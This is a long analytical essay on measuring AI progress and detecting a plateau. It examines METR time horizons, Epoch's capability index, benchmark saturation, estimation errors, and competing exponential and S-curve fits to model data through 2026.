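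Epoch's 2026 study prepared its data in four ways to check that irregular releases were not driving the results. The first used only models that set a record on release, and the second used all the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third assigned each day the best score so far. The fourth drew a straight line from each record to the next, so that a burst of small releases would not look like faster progress. The conclusions held in all four. But the fourth method can't be used for live monitoring, because it requires knowing the next record. Daily values also don't provide 365 observations a year for the formula, since most of them repeat the same model's score.

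Measurements can be missing, late or revised. METR warns that its published time horizons don't cover all of the most capable models, because it has limited capacity and skips some releases. In May 2026, its list of unmeasured models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and the wait before publication is often longer. If the number of measured models fell from twelve a year to four, the delay in detecting a slowdown would grow by 44%, assuming errors scatter around a trend line.

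ECI scores change as new results come in. In Epoch's analysis of data up to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0. In the September 2026 list they score 153.1 and 153.3, which reverses their order. Revisions of one or two points are as large as the usual scatter around the trend, and anyone running a CUSUM on the earlier scores would have to start it again.

The most capable models may not be public. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. On the company's own version of the index, that model scored about 5.8 points above the earlier trend, while Claude Opus 4.7, released generally the same month, scored about 1 point above it. An outsider who saw only Opus 4.7 would have concluded that nothing had changed. Conversely, if progress stalled inside the companies, the public curve could keep rising for a while as they released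 models they had finished months earlier.

Giving outside evaluators access to internal models can narrow this gap. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the website Globaia, METR's later estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress was higher than the company's published figure, mainly because it included newer unreleased models. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public cannot check how METR reached the estimate.

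### Watching many curves

People constantly track dozens of AI benchmarks, several indices and many companies. If they test twenty independent curves once each at the 5% significance level and none has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, and the curve that sets it off is the one most likely to make the news.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of curves, which for 20 curves means a 0.25% test on each. The factor 2.8 in the delay formulas then rises to about 3.9, so watching more curves can delay the warning from each one. The delay grows by about a quarter if the data scatter around a line and nearly doubles if shocks accumulate. In the second case, a halving of ECI growth would take almost five years to recognise instead of two and a half.

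Curves that describe the same models are not independent. Twenty related curves produce fewer separate false alarms than twenty unrelated ones, but their errors tend to coincide, so a single flaw can bend several at once. The three measures that showed acceleration in Epoch's study rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where companies have concentrated their training, so their agreement is weaker evidence about other abilities than three separate results would be.

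Closely related curves can also show different trends. A reader commenting on *METR Time Horizons* observed that after OpenAI's o3, the length of task models complete 80% of the time seemed to have returned to an earlier, slower trend. The length they complete 50% of the time showed no such slowdown, though another reader suspected that noise had inflated the newest values. Anyone could have argued for or against a slowdown by choosing one curve over the other, and there were too few models since o3 to resolve the question with either.

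Choosing the measure beforehand removes much of this freedom. Epoch, for example, picked its six-month forecasting horizon before comparing the curves. Someone watching for a plateau could also choose one main curve, the smallest slowdown worth detecting and the alarm threshold in advance, and treat a slowdown in any other curve as a reason to look more closely. Todd instead checks for a possible acceleration in 2026 by reading benchmarks alongside company revenue, researchers' productivity and the price of computing power. These have different sources of error, so a change that appears in several is less likely to be a quirk of one test. But they can also change for reasons other than overall AI progress, as when AI revenue seemed to be accelerating mostly because one company, Anthropic, was catching up with OpenAI.

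## When does a flat AI curve mean only that the test has run out?

Any test for a slowdown relies on its measure staying equally sensitive as models improve. Benchmarks lose sensitivity as models approach the maximum score, and even the time horizon, which has no maximum, is measured on a limited set of tasks.

### Why a percentage score has to bend

MMLU, a set of nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, was for years the most widely quoted AI benchmark. The table lists the published scores of some leading models.

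| Model | Release | MMLU score | Points gained per year since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 44% | – |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 68% | 13 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 86% | 19 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 92% | 3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 93% | 3 |

Each question has four options, so guessing gives about 25%, roughly what the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored. The whole series of scores is an S-curve. The time horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about 110 minutes for o3, almost five doublings, so someone who saw only the scores would wrongly conclude that AI progress had nearly stopped in 2023.

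The reason lies in the formula that links capability to the expected score. If p is the score as a fraction and α is the benchmark's slope, then

growth of score = α × p × (1 − p) × growth of capability

The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the score p is 50%, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%. A model at 99% would have to improve 25 times as fast as a model at 50% to gain points at the same rate. As long as capability keeps rising, the score must eventually flatten, whether capability grows steadily, speeds up or slows down. Scores also change slowly near zero, so a test that is far too hard hides progress too.

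In theory, plotting the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the share of questions answered correctly, removes the flattening near 100%. In practice, scores that high depend on a handful of questions. On a test with 1,000 questions, 99% and 99.5% differ by five answers. A few percent of MMLU's questions also have wrong or ambiguous official answers, so even a perfect model would score below 100%. A good way to check whether a test has run out is to see whether most of the questions that the best models still get wrong are faulty.

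### How METR turns passes and failures into hours

The version of the task suite that METR used for most of 2026 had about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. Typically, about four professionals attempted each task. METR set the task's length to the geometric mean of their successful times, so times of two and eight hours would give a length of four hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had too few valid human times and used an expert's estimate instead.

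An AI model usually gets eight attempts at each task, and an automatic scorer marks every attempt as a pass or a failure. The logistic curve that METR fits to the results is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task length, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting software looks for the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable, and gives each task less weight if it comes from a large family. The length at which the model should succeed 80% of the time follows from the same two numbers:

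80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. Those values imply a β of about 0.6, which gives these predictions.

| Task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |

No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours, so the data ended before the curve had fallen far below 50%.

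METR gets an error bar by repeatedly drawing random samples of task families, tasks and attempts and refitting the curve to each sample. It uses release dates only afterwards, to calculate the doubling time, so the fitting method does not assume exponential growth.

Repeated attempts at the same task add less information than one might expect. Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian calculated in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026) that if the attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all passes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%. Precision depends mainly on the number of different tasks, and there were few long ones.

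### At the edge of the task suite

Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally. The suite had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably, leaving only five that it never solved.

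The upper limit of 66 hours is more than twice the length of the longest task, so it depends on the assumed shape of the curve beyond the data. The whole interval covers a 12-fold range, or 3.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because the models are tested on the same tasks and share some errors. Even so, if the next model had also scored 12 hours, METR could not have told a plateau from another doubling. Jonas Moss showed in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that four growth models with very different forecasts fit METR's data about equally well.

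When models saturate a test, their percentage scores go flat, but estimates of their time horizons become noisy and sensitive to the method of analysis. In March 2026 Alexander Barry of METR measured how much various analytical choices affected these estimates.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Correcting an error in the fitting method | Up to 20% lower for recent models |
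| Using other reasonable curve shapes | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Using only private tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for others |
| Allowing for noise in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower for the best models, but anywhere from 0 to 60% |
| Capping task lengths at eight hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |

METR's 12-hour figure already includes the first correction. The other changes overlap, so they cannot simply be added up. Barry considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of them.

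A few tasks can substantially change a model's measured horizon. On private tasks alone, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this excluded four research-engineering tasks from RE-Bench. Claude Opus 4.5 had averaged 25% on those four tasks, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, averaged 97%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry thinks the high scores are probably genuine.

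Noise in the recorded task lengths inflates the estimates for the best models. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. With this much noise, the tasks with the longest recorded lengths are probably shorter than recorded, and it is mostly the best models that are credited with solving them.

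Easy tasks cause a more surprising problem. The fitting method penalises a curve ten times as much for a failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% as for a failure on a 50% task. Even good models occasionally fail trivial tasks, so the best fit is a flatter curve, which crosses 50% at a greater task length. Barry tested this by changing every failure of Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The altered record was strictly better than the real one, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. A new model that was more reliable on short tasks and no worse on long ones could therefore appear less capable than its predecessor.

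These errors are still small compared with the trend. A 30% reduction is about half a doubling, which at the recent pace delays a milestone by two months. The errors matter more for deciding whether progress has slowed over the last few models.

### METR's longer tasks

METR's old chart ended in May 2026 with Claude Mythos, when METR no longer trusted its test suite to measure the best models. The lack of later points could have looked like a stall. On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published a new version that included more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer, and it showed that the exponential trend had continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this task length is doubling roughly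 every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at METR's original seven-month doubling time.

So AI progress had continued beyond what the old task suite could measure. METR needed new tasks to show this, because reanalyzing the old ones could not have distinguished a model with a 40-hour time horizon from one with a 100-hour horizon with much confidence.

Models did much worse where success required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them found none useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

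A likely explanation is how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. This works well for code and mathematics because a computer can check the answer immediately. It is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as with a new research direction, which may take months to evaluate.

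Finding no useful evaluations shows that the models could not yet do this job, but not whether they were getting closer. A test can miss progress when models score zero, just as it can when they score 100%. A graded scale that awarded some points for a flawed but promising design would give METR a trend to follow.

### Is every doubling an equal step?

On METR's chart, going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon looks like the same amount of progress as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian found that the first step is much easier for AI. They re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models, estimating from the data how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans, whereas METR assumes a straight line on a logarithmic time scale. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so a model with a 15-minute horizon was only slightly more capable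 than one with a 4-minute horizon. Their method predicted results on unseen task families better than the straight-line method on all twelve measures they used, and much of the gain came from models in this range.

Growth in the horizon can slow even when ability improves steadily, because difficulty may rise unevenly with task length. Suppose that AI ability rises by one unit a year. If tasks ten times as long are only half a unit harder, the horizon grows 100-fold in a year. If models then reach a range where such tasks are two units harder, the horizon grows only 3.2-fold in a year, although ability is still rising at the same rate. Uneven difficulty can also hide a real slowdown, because where longer tasks are hardly more difficult, even a small gain in ability raises the horizon a lot.

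This does not seem to have distorted the published trend much. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it to hours, and after rescaling, those estimates were almost identical to METR's horizons. METR assumes a straight line through the flat region, so its chart follows ability more closely than a strictly correct time horizon would. For the strongest models, the methods gave nearly the same success curves.

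Nguyen and Fithian's data stop at 30-hour tasks, and they warn that the relationship could change for longer ones. METR's new suite extends into that range. If the horizon's growth slows or speeds up there, researchers should first check whether the new tasks are unusually hard or easy for their length.

METR treats its estimate of how long each task takes a human as exact, and it ignores failed human attempts. Another re-analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), published under a pseudonym on 29 November, allows for the uncertainty in these times and carries it through to the final results.

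| Change | Effect on horizons | Effect on doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Including uncertainty in human times | Error bars 14% wider | Less than 10% |
| A consistent error as large as the spread between people | Up or down by a factor of 2.3 | Less than 10% |
| Counting failed human attempts | 28–47% higher | Less than 10% |

The doubling time barely changes because a constant factor cancels out. If every task really takes twice as long as recorded, every horizon doubles, which moves the whole line up on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope.

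If METR overestimates the lengths of only the long tasks, the error does not cancel out of the growth rate and could make a slowdown look like steady growth. Suppose its lengths are right for tasks up to two hours but increasingly too high beyond that, so that tasks listed at 16 hours really take eight. A rise in the recorded horizon from one minute to 16 hours is about ten doublings, of which nine are real, so the long-run pace is overstated by only about 11%. But the last three recorded doublings, from 2 to 16 hours, are really two, so the recent pace is overstated by 50%.

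Most of the longest tasks have estimated lengths rather than times from successful human attempts. According to METR's Thomas Kwa, his colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out that a consistent error in those estimates could have misled METR about how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler suggests that the people who attempted the harder tasks may have been more skilled, which would make the recorded times too short and the true pace faster than the chart shows. Public data cannot test this. METR's long-run doubling time is solid, but these possible errors make a change in pace over the last few models much less certain, and a plateau warning depends on detecting such a change.

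### Work inside the companies

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that AI benchmark charts have little to do with real work. He compares benchmark time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on tasks their own staff gave to AI. Few models have both an ECI score and a recent METR measurement, so he converts ECI scores into time horizons. For the same models, the converted 80% horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, the conversion gave 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes.

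Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If he is right, the benchmark trend could continue while progress on useful work slows.

OpenAI's own publications support part of this. Its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) is named for how unevenly its coding agents perform. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs finished models. An average across these tasks depends heavily on how much of each kind researchers give the agents.

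Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a horizon of minutes at 80% reliability, because a system can complete some well-defined tasks that take days and still fail more than a fifth of ordinary half-hour requests.

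In an addendum, Naam responds to the objection that the ECI may not be the ideal measure. The conversion does seem to inflate the gap. In February, METR directly measured an 80% horizon of a little over one hour for Opus 4.6. If that horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached four to five hours by September, which is far below 26.7 hours but still more than 20 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

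Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies in Naam's comparison. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's latest pace. OpenAI's and Google's models would then have to be about as capable as Anthropic's were in spring 2025, which is not credible for publicly available models. Redactions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) make Anthropic's unreleased models harder to judge from outside. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could help other developers. Naam calls on Anthropic to publish data like OpenAI's.

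The third objection, that some real tasks are impossible, is more serious. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that doesn't exist, or leave out information the agent needs. METR can remove such tasks from its suite, but a company's records include them. Given Opus 4.6's success curve, a small share of impossible tasks would greatly shorten its 80% horizon.

| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
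|---|---|---|
| None | 12 hours | 71 minutes |
| 10% | 8.3 hours | 22 minutes |
| 15% | 6.6 hours | 7 minutes |
| 20% or more | 6 hours or less | None |

The 50% horizon allows a fairer comparison because impossible tasks affect it much less. If an 80% horizon of 12 minutes and a 46% success rate at around three hours describe the same mix of work, OpenAI's 50% horizon is roughly two hours, while METR's new figure is about 40 hours. The gap is again about twentyfold, so Naam is right that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do with everyday research tasks.

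His claim about slow growth has weaker support. Four months is only about one doubling on METR's trend, and researchers change what they delegate as agents improve. OpenAI wrote in September that its agents were handling increasingly complex tasks. If researchers delegate easy three-hour jobs one month and difficult ones the next, the success rate on three-hour jobs can stay flat while the agents get better. A company could test for this by saving a sample of real requests from June and giving them to each later model.

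### Errors that hide a plateau

A gap between benchmarks and real work does not by itself hide a plateau. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the fixes that pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives poor code quality and broken conventions as the reasons. If maintainers always reject half, the number of acceptable fixes rises and levels off along with the score. The score misrepresents the trend only if the rejected share changes.

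If companies train their models for the kinds of tasks that appear in benchmarks, scores could keep rising after progress in other work has stopped. Kwa notes that any task a computer can grade can also become training material, which makes it hard to design tests that do not overstate real-world performance. Adding more benchmarks would help little if, as a critic of METR's chart argued on the website Transformer, the leading companies aggressively train for those too.

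The size of this effect is unclear, but AI ability already varies widely between kinds of work. When METR applied its method to other fields, horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, while horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. Progress could stop in one field while continuing in another.

False plateaus are easier to detect than hidden ones. If a score has flattened because the test is too easy, or because researchers have started to delegate harder work, newer models will still beat older ones on a fixed set of harder tasks. Detecting a hidden plateau requires tasks that developers have not trained their models for, and people to grade the answers. METR's test of AI-designed evaluations meets both requirements, but a single round of results cannot show a trend. Until METR has repeated such tests over several generations of models, progress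 in judgement could stall unnoticed while the time horizon keeps doubling every few months.

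## Do AI data from 2019 to 2026 fit an exponential or an S-curve?

If METR's time horizon levels off on a suite with enough long tasks, it has probably reached a real limit. Two research groups have looked for signs of leveling off in nearly the same horizons. One found exponential growth with no sign of slowing, and the other found an S-curve already past its inflection point. They disagree largely because they measured their curves' errors in different units.

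### METR's exponential

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR tested 12 frontier models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to o3 in April 2025, on 170 tasks. Most of the tasks were too hard to measure the oldest models, since GPT-3 failed everything that takes a person a minute or longer. METR therefore wrote 66 tasks that take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four files. With these included, GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds and o3 had one of 110 minutes, about 3,300 times as long.

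Kwa and colleagues then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon:

log(horizon) = a + b × release date

The slope b gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) reports an earlier estimate of 212 days, and 213 days for the horizon at 80% success. It concludes that models will take 14 months to go from 50% to 80% reliability on the same tasks.

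The line explained at least 96% of the variation in the logarithms, but almost any steadily rising curve will score highly on data that grow 3,300-fold. Kwa and colleagues also tried a linear trend and a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a finite date, and both fitted poorly. They considered a logistic curve but thought that 12 models were too few to fit its extra constant. They wrote that without evidence of levelling off, it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau".

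METR has since given two reasons for not using a logistic curve. The first is that it fits poorly because growth has not slowed. The second is that small changes in early data can produce wildly different ceilings. The second reason is convincing, but the first is not, because growth towards a distant ceiling would not have slowed noticeably yet either. Jonas Moss's re-analysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, found that curves with very different forecasts fit the data equally well. The exponential reached a one-month horizon in September 2028 on average and an accelerating curve in November 2027, while a curve with a ceiling on ability almost never reached it.

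Growth has also sped up. In the original paper, o3 was already above the long-run trend, by a margin that chance would rarely produce. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which uses the same method with more long tasks. Dror Poleg's data dashboard, which draws on METR's results, gives a doubling time of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023. On the old tasks, the figure since 2023 had been about 165 days, so part of the faster pace comes from the choice of tasks.

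Errors in task lengths can have a larger effect. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks, but around 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, where task lengths are annotators' estimates. When METR timed people on four of the SWE-bench tasks estimated to be shortest, they took 33 minutes on average instead of about 4. If easy tasks take longer than recorded, weaker models' horizons are underestimated and growth looks faster than it is.

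People use "the exponential" to describe both a constant doubling time since 2019 and one that shortened around 2024. These are different hypotheses, and only the first is a single exponential.

### An S-curve past its midpoint

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) makes the case for an S-curve. It fits a logistic curve with three constants to METR's time horizons for 15 frontier models, ending with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. The curve's inflection point falls on 6 June 2025, about five months before the last observation.

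"Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?" argues that the data do not support exponential growth and that a plateau soon is at least plausible. It also says that METR had fitted an S-curve, found an inflection far in the future and ruled out an early plateau on that basis. METR's revised paper claims less, since it calls such a prediction essentially impossible.

Ge and colleagues say they aim to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and they say continued exponential growth is also plausible. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but in its abstract they also disclaim any "rigorous forecast".

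### Base models multiplied by reasoning

The paper's second model tries to explain why growth could look exponential until shortly before it stops. It divides AI capability into the base model and the later training that teaches it to reason:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning ability each follow an S-curve over time, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each term contributes. Ge and colleagues multiply the two terms because reasoning is of little use without a good base model and makes a good one much better. They estimate that base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own on 6 June 2026. Growth in reasoning kept the total rising as base ability flattened.

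A series of S-curves can look like an exponential. Suppose that a new technology arrives every 21 months and each one eventually multiplies the horizon by eight, which is three doublings. The horizon then doubles every seven months on average, even though each technology has its own ceiling. If no new technology arrives, growth ends when the gains from the latest one level off.

Their theorem describes a simpler version, which multiplies k S-curves with inflection points spaced α apart:

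f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, x is time, and α is at least 2. Well before its inflection point, each factor grows at a rate of about 1, and well after it, the factor hardly grows. The growth rate of the whole product is therefore roughly the number of factors that have not yet flattened. With four factors, it starts at 4 and falls to 3, 2, 1 and finally 0. Ge and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that match this pattern. Before time 0 the product grows like e^(kx), and after the last inflection point it stays between one quarter and 1. In between it follows approximately

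f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2) × (k − x/α)²)

The bounds in this middle stretch are loose. With α = 2 and two factors yet to flatten, the upper bound is about 1,100 times the lower bound.

The theorem also supports the argument less than it first appears to. The growth rate of this product can only fall, so its curve bends downwards throughout on a logarithmic scale, whereas METR's data bend slightly upwards. The fitted model can reproduce an upward bend because its reasoning factor starts at 1 and takes effect only when reasoning models appear, but the theorem does not cover that model. The date of the plateau comes entirely from the fit, because the theorem cannot provide one.

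The authors acknowledge that their main assumption, that progress will plateau unless there are significant breakthroughs, is "baked into" the model. They add that nobody has validated the multiplication in practice, that AI progress has more than two components, and that they scored every curve on the data used to fit it. The table gives those scores.

| Curve | Mean squared error (minutes²) | Typical error |
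|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, flexible curves | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The single S-curve had an advantage because it was the only model fitted to minimise this error. METR's line was fitted to minimise errors in logarithms, and the three two-part models were fitted to predict individual passes and failures. Ge and colleagues themselves call the comparison unfair for this reason.

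### Errors in minutes and errors in doublings

Minimising squared errors in minutes penalises a 30-minute error equally for every model, while minimising errors in logarithms does the same for an error of a factor of two. The choice matters a great deal for horizons that range from seconds to hours.

The paper doesn't state the S-curve's ceiling, but refitting the curve to METR's original horizons, with the inflection point held at 6 June 2025, gives about 205 minutes, or nearly three and a half hours. The refitted curve has a mean squared error of 26, close to the published 27. An exponential fitted to the logarithms of the same 15 models' horizons has a doubling time of 198 days and a mean squared error of about 330, also close to the published figure. The table compares the two refitted curves with METR's measurements.

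| Model | METR's horizon | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | 2 seconds | 1.4 seconds | 0.0001 seconds |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 9 minutes | 10 minutes | 2 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 39 minutes | 39 minutes | 39 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 137 minutes | 92 minutes | 129 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | 162 minutes | 131 minutes | 164 minutes |

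The S-curve's early doubling time is 87 days, so its value for GPT-2 is about 16,000 times too small. That error is only 2 seconds, which makes no difference to a fit measured in minutes. The S-curve therefore in effect describes the models released since 2024.

When error is measured in minutes, the exponential does badly because it underestimates the newest models. More than 90% of its squared error comes from underestimating o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The S-curve's advantage in that comparison is therefore mostly evidence that progress had sped up, so it is a poor argument for a plateau.

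Fitting an exponential directly in minutes lowers its error from about 330 to about 90. The S-curve, which has one more constant, still fits better because the last few horizons rose by roughly equal numbers of minutes instead of equal percentages. Fitting in logarithms reverses the result, because the 15 horizons then bend upwards overall. A logistic curve fits them best with an infinite ceiling, which makes it an exponential.

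Logarithms suit these data better than minutes, because the uncertainty in a horizon grows with its length. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR (2026) gives an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. An interval more than 18 hours wide would make no sense for GPT-2. Ordinary least squares works best when the errors are similar in size, which is roughly true of these horizons in logarithms but clearly not in minutes.

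But GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 largely determine the slope of the logarithmic fit because they are much older than the other models. A model's influence on the slope depends on its squared deviation from the average release date, and these three contribute almost three quarters of the total. The fitted line therefore reacts slowly to a recent change of pace. Fitting recent models separately, still in logarithms, would be a better way to watch for a plateau, despite the wider error bars.

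### How the curves did on later models

Ge and colleagues' data end on 19 November 2025, five days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. The next table extends three curves, each fitted either to the same 15 models or to the ten of them released since 2024. Values are in hours.

| | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Mythos Preview (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's estimate | 4.8 | 12 | Roughly 16 or more |
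| 95% interval | 1.8 to 20.4 | 5.3 to 66 | – |
| S-curve | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Exponential, all 15 models | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Exponential, models since 2024 | 3.7 | 5.4 | 7.3 |

The figure for Mythos Preview is only a rough minimum, because of METR's 16-hour limit.

The S-curve's forecast for Opus 4.5 was too low but inside METR's interval, so that result alone could not refute the curve. The Opus 4.6 result could, because even the bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, is well above the curve's ceiling of 3.4 hours. METR's change of tasks does not explain the miss. According to Understanding AI, the new suite raised GPT-5's horizon from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 3 hours. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives about 4.5 hours, still below Opus 4.6's interval.

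Two of the estimates above the paper's ceiling were public before the preprint's date of 9 February 2026. METR published its estimate for Opus 4.5 in December 2025 and its estimate of about six hours for GPT-5.2 on 4 February.

The Astral Codex Ten essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ranks the paper first in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame", ahead of repeated forecasts that solar deployment would level off and that birth rates would stop falling. The essay is right about this curve, but its list contains only false predictions of a plateau. It leaves out cases such as processor clock speeds, which did level off, so it cannot show how often predictions of a plateau are false.

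The exponentials also predicted poorly. The one fitted to all 15 models predicted 2.9 hours for Opus 4.6, slightly less than the S-curve did. The faster exponential's prediction for Opus 4.6 was barely inside the interval, and its prediction for Mythos Preview was less than half of METR's rough minimum. These results are evidence against both an early plateau and a constant doubling time since 2019. They fit better with growth that sped up around 2024 and may have sped up again since.

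The two-part model's forecast matched METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, so only later data could test one against the other. But the exponential had reached only about five hours by then, so both were already far below the measurements for Opus 4.6. The model's ceiling was also too low. An S-curve can at most double after its inflection point, and both of the model's components would have passed theirs by 6 June 2026, when the forecast was about 4.4 hours. The forecast could therefore rise at most fourfold from there, to less than 18 hours, while METR's November figure for the best recent models is about 40 hours.

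Nothing unusual happened around the predicted inflection point for reasoning either. On 9 June, three days after the predicted date, METR (2026) reported that it had tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved. METR could not find the model's upper limit with those tasks but judged the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance. The model still misread subtle instructions and, on an open-ended research task, chose poor measures of success.

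These misses refute the published S-curve and the two-part model's forecast, but they cannot rule out every logistic curve. For example, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours would look almost exponential up to 40 hours. At 40 hours, it would have reached 4% of its ceiling and its growth rate would still be 96% of the original rate. No available measurement is precise enough to detect that difference.

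The idea behind the two-part model also remains plausible. Epoch AI found that reasoning models follow a separate, faster trend, which agrees with Ge and colleagues about what changed in 2024. They differ on whether that source of growth is nearly exhausted. Ge and colleagues said that exponential growth could continue if breakthroughs continued, and someone could now argue that a new breakthrough arrived in 2026. But if supporters can add another S-curve whenever the existing ones fall short of the data, no data can count against the theory. To make it testable, they would need to say beforehand what qualifies as a breakthrough and how much growth it should add.

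A fairer test would fix both curves and their error bars on a set date, then score them on later models. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) does part of this for the exponential, fitting it to frontier models from before coding agents spread and checking it against later ones. Following METR's rule, it leaves out time horizons above 16 hours. The check could still detect a plateau at ten hours, but it would exclude the models furthest above the trend.

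### Calls that came too early

The best-known earlier claims of a plateau came in November 2024. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. These claims were about scaling up pretraining, and they may well have been right about that. Many commentators concluded more broadly that AI progress was ending. The longest horizon METR had measured for a model released by then was about 29 minutes. A year later, Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes, ten times as long.

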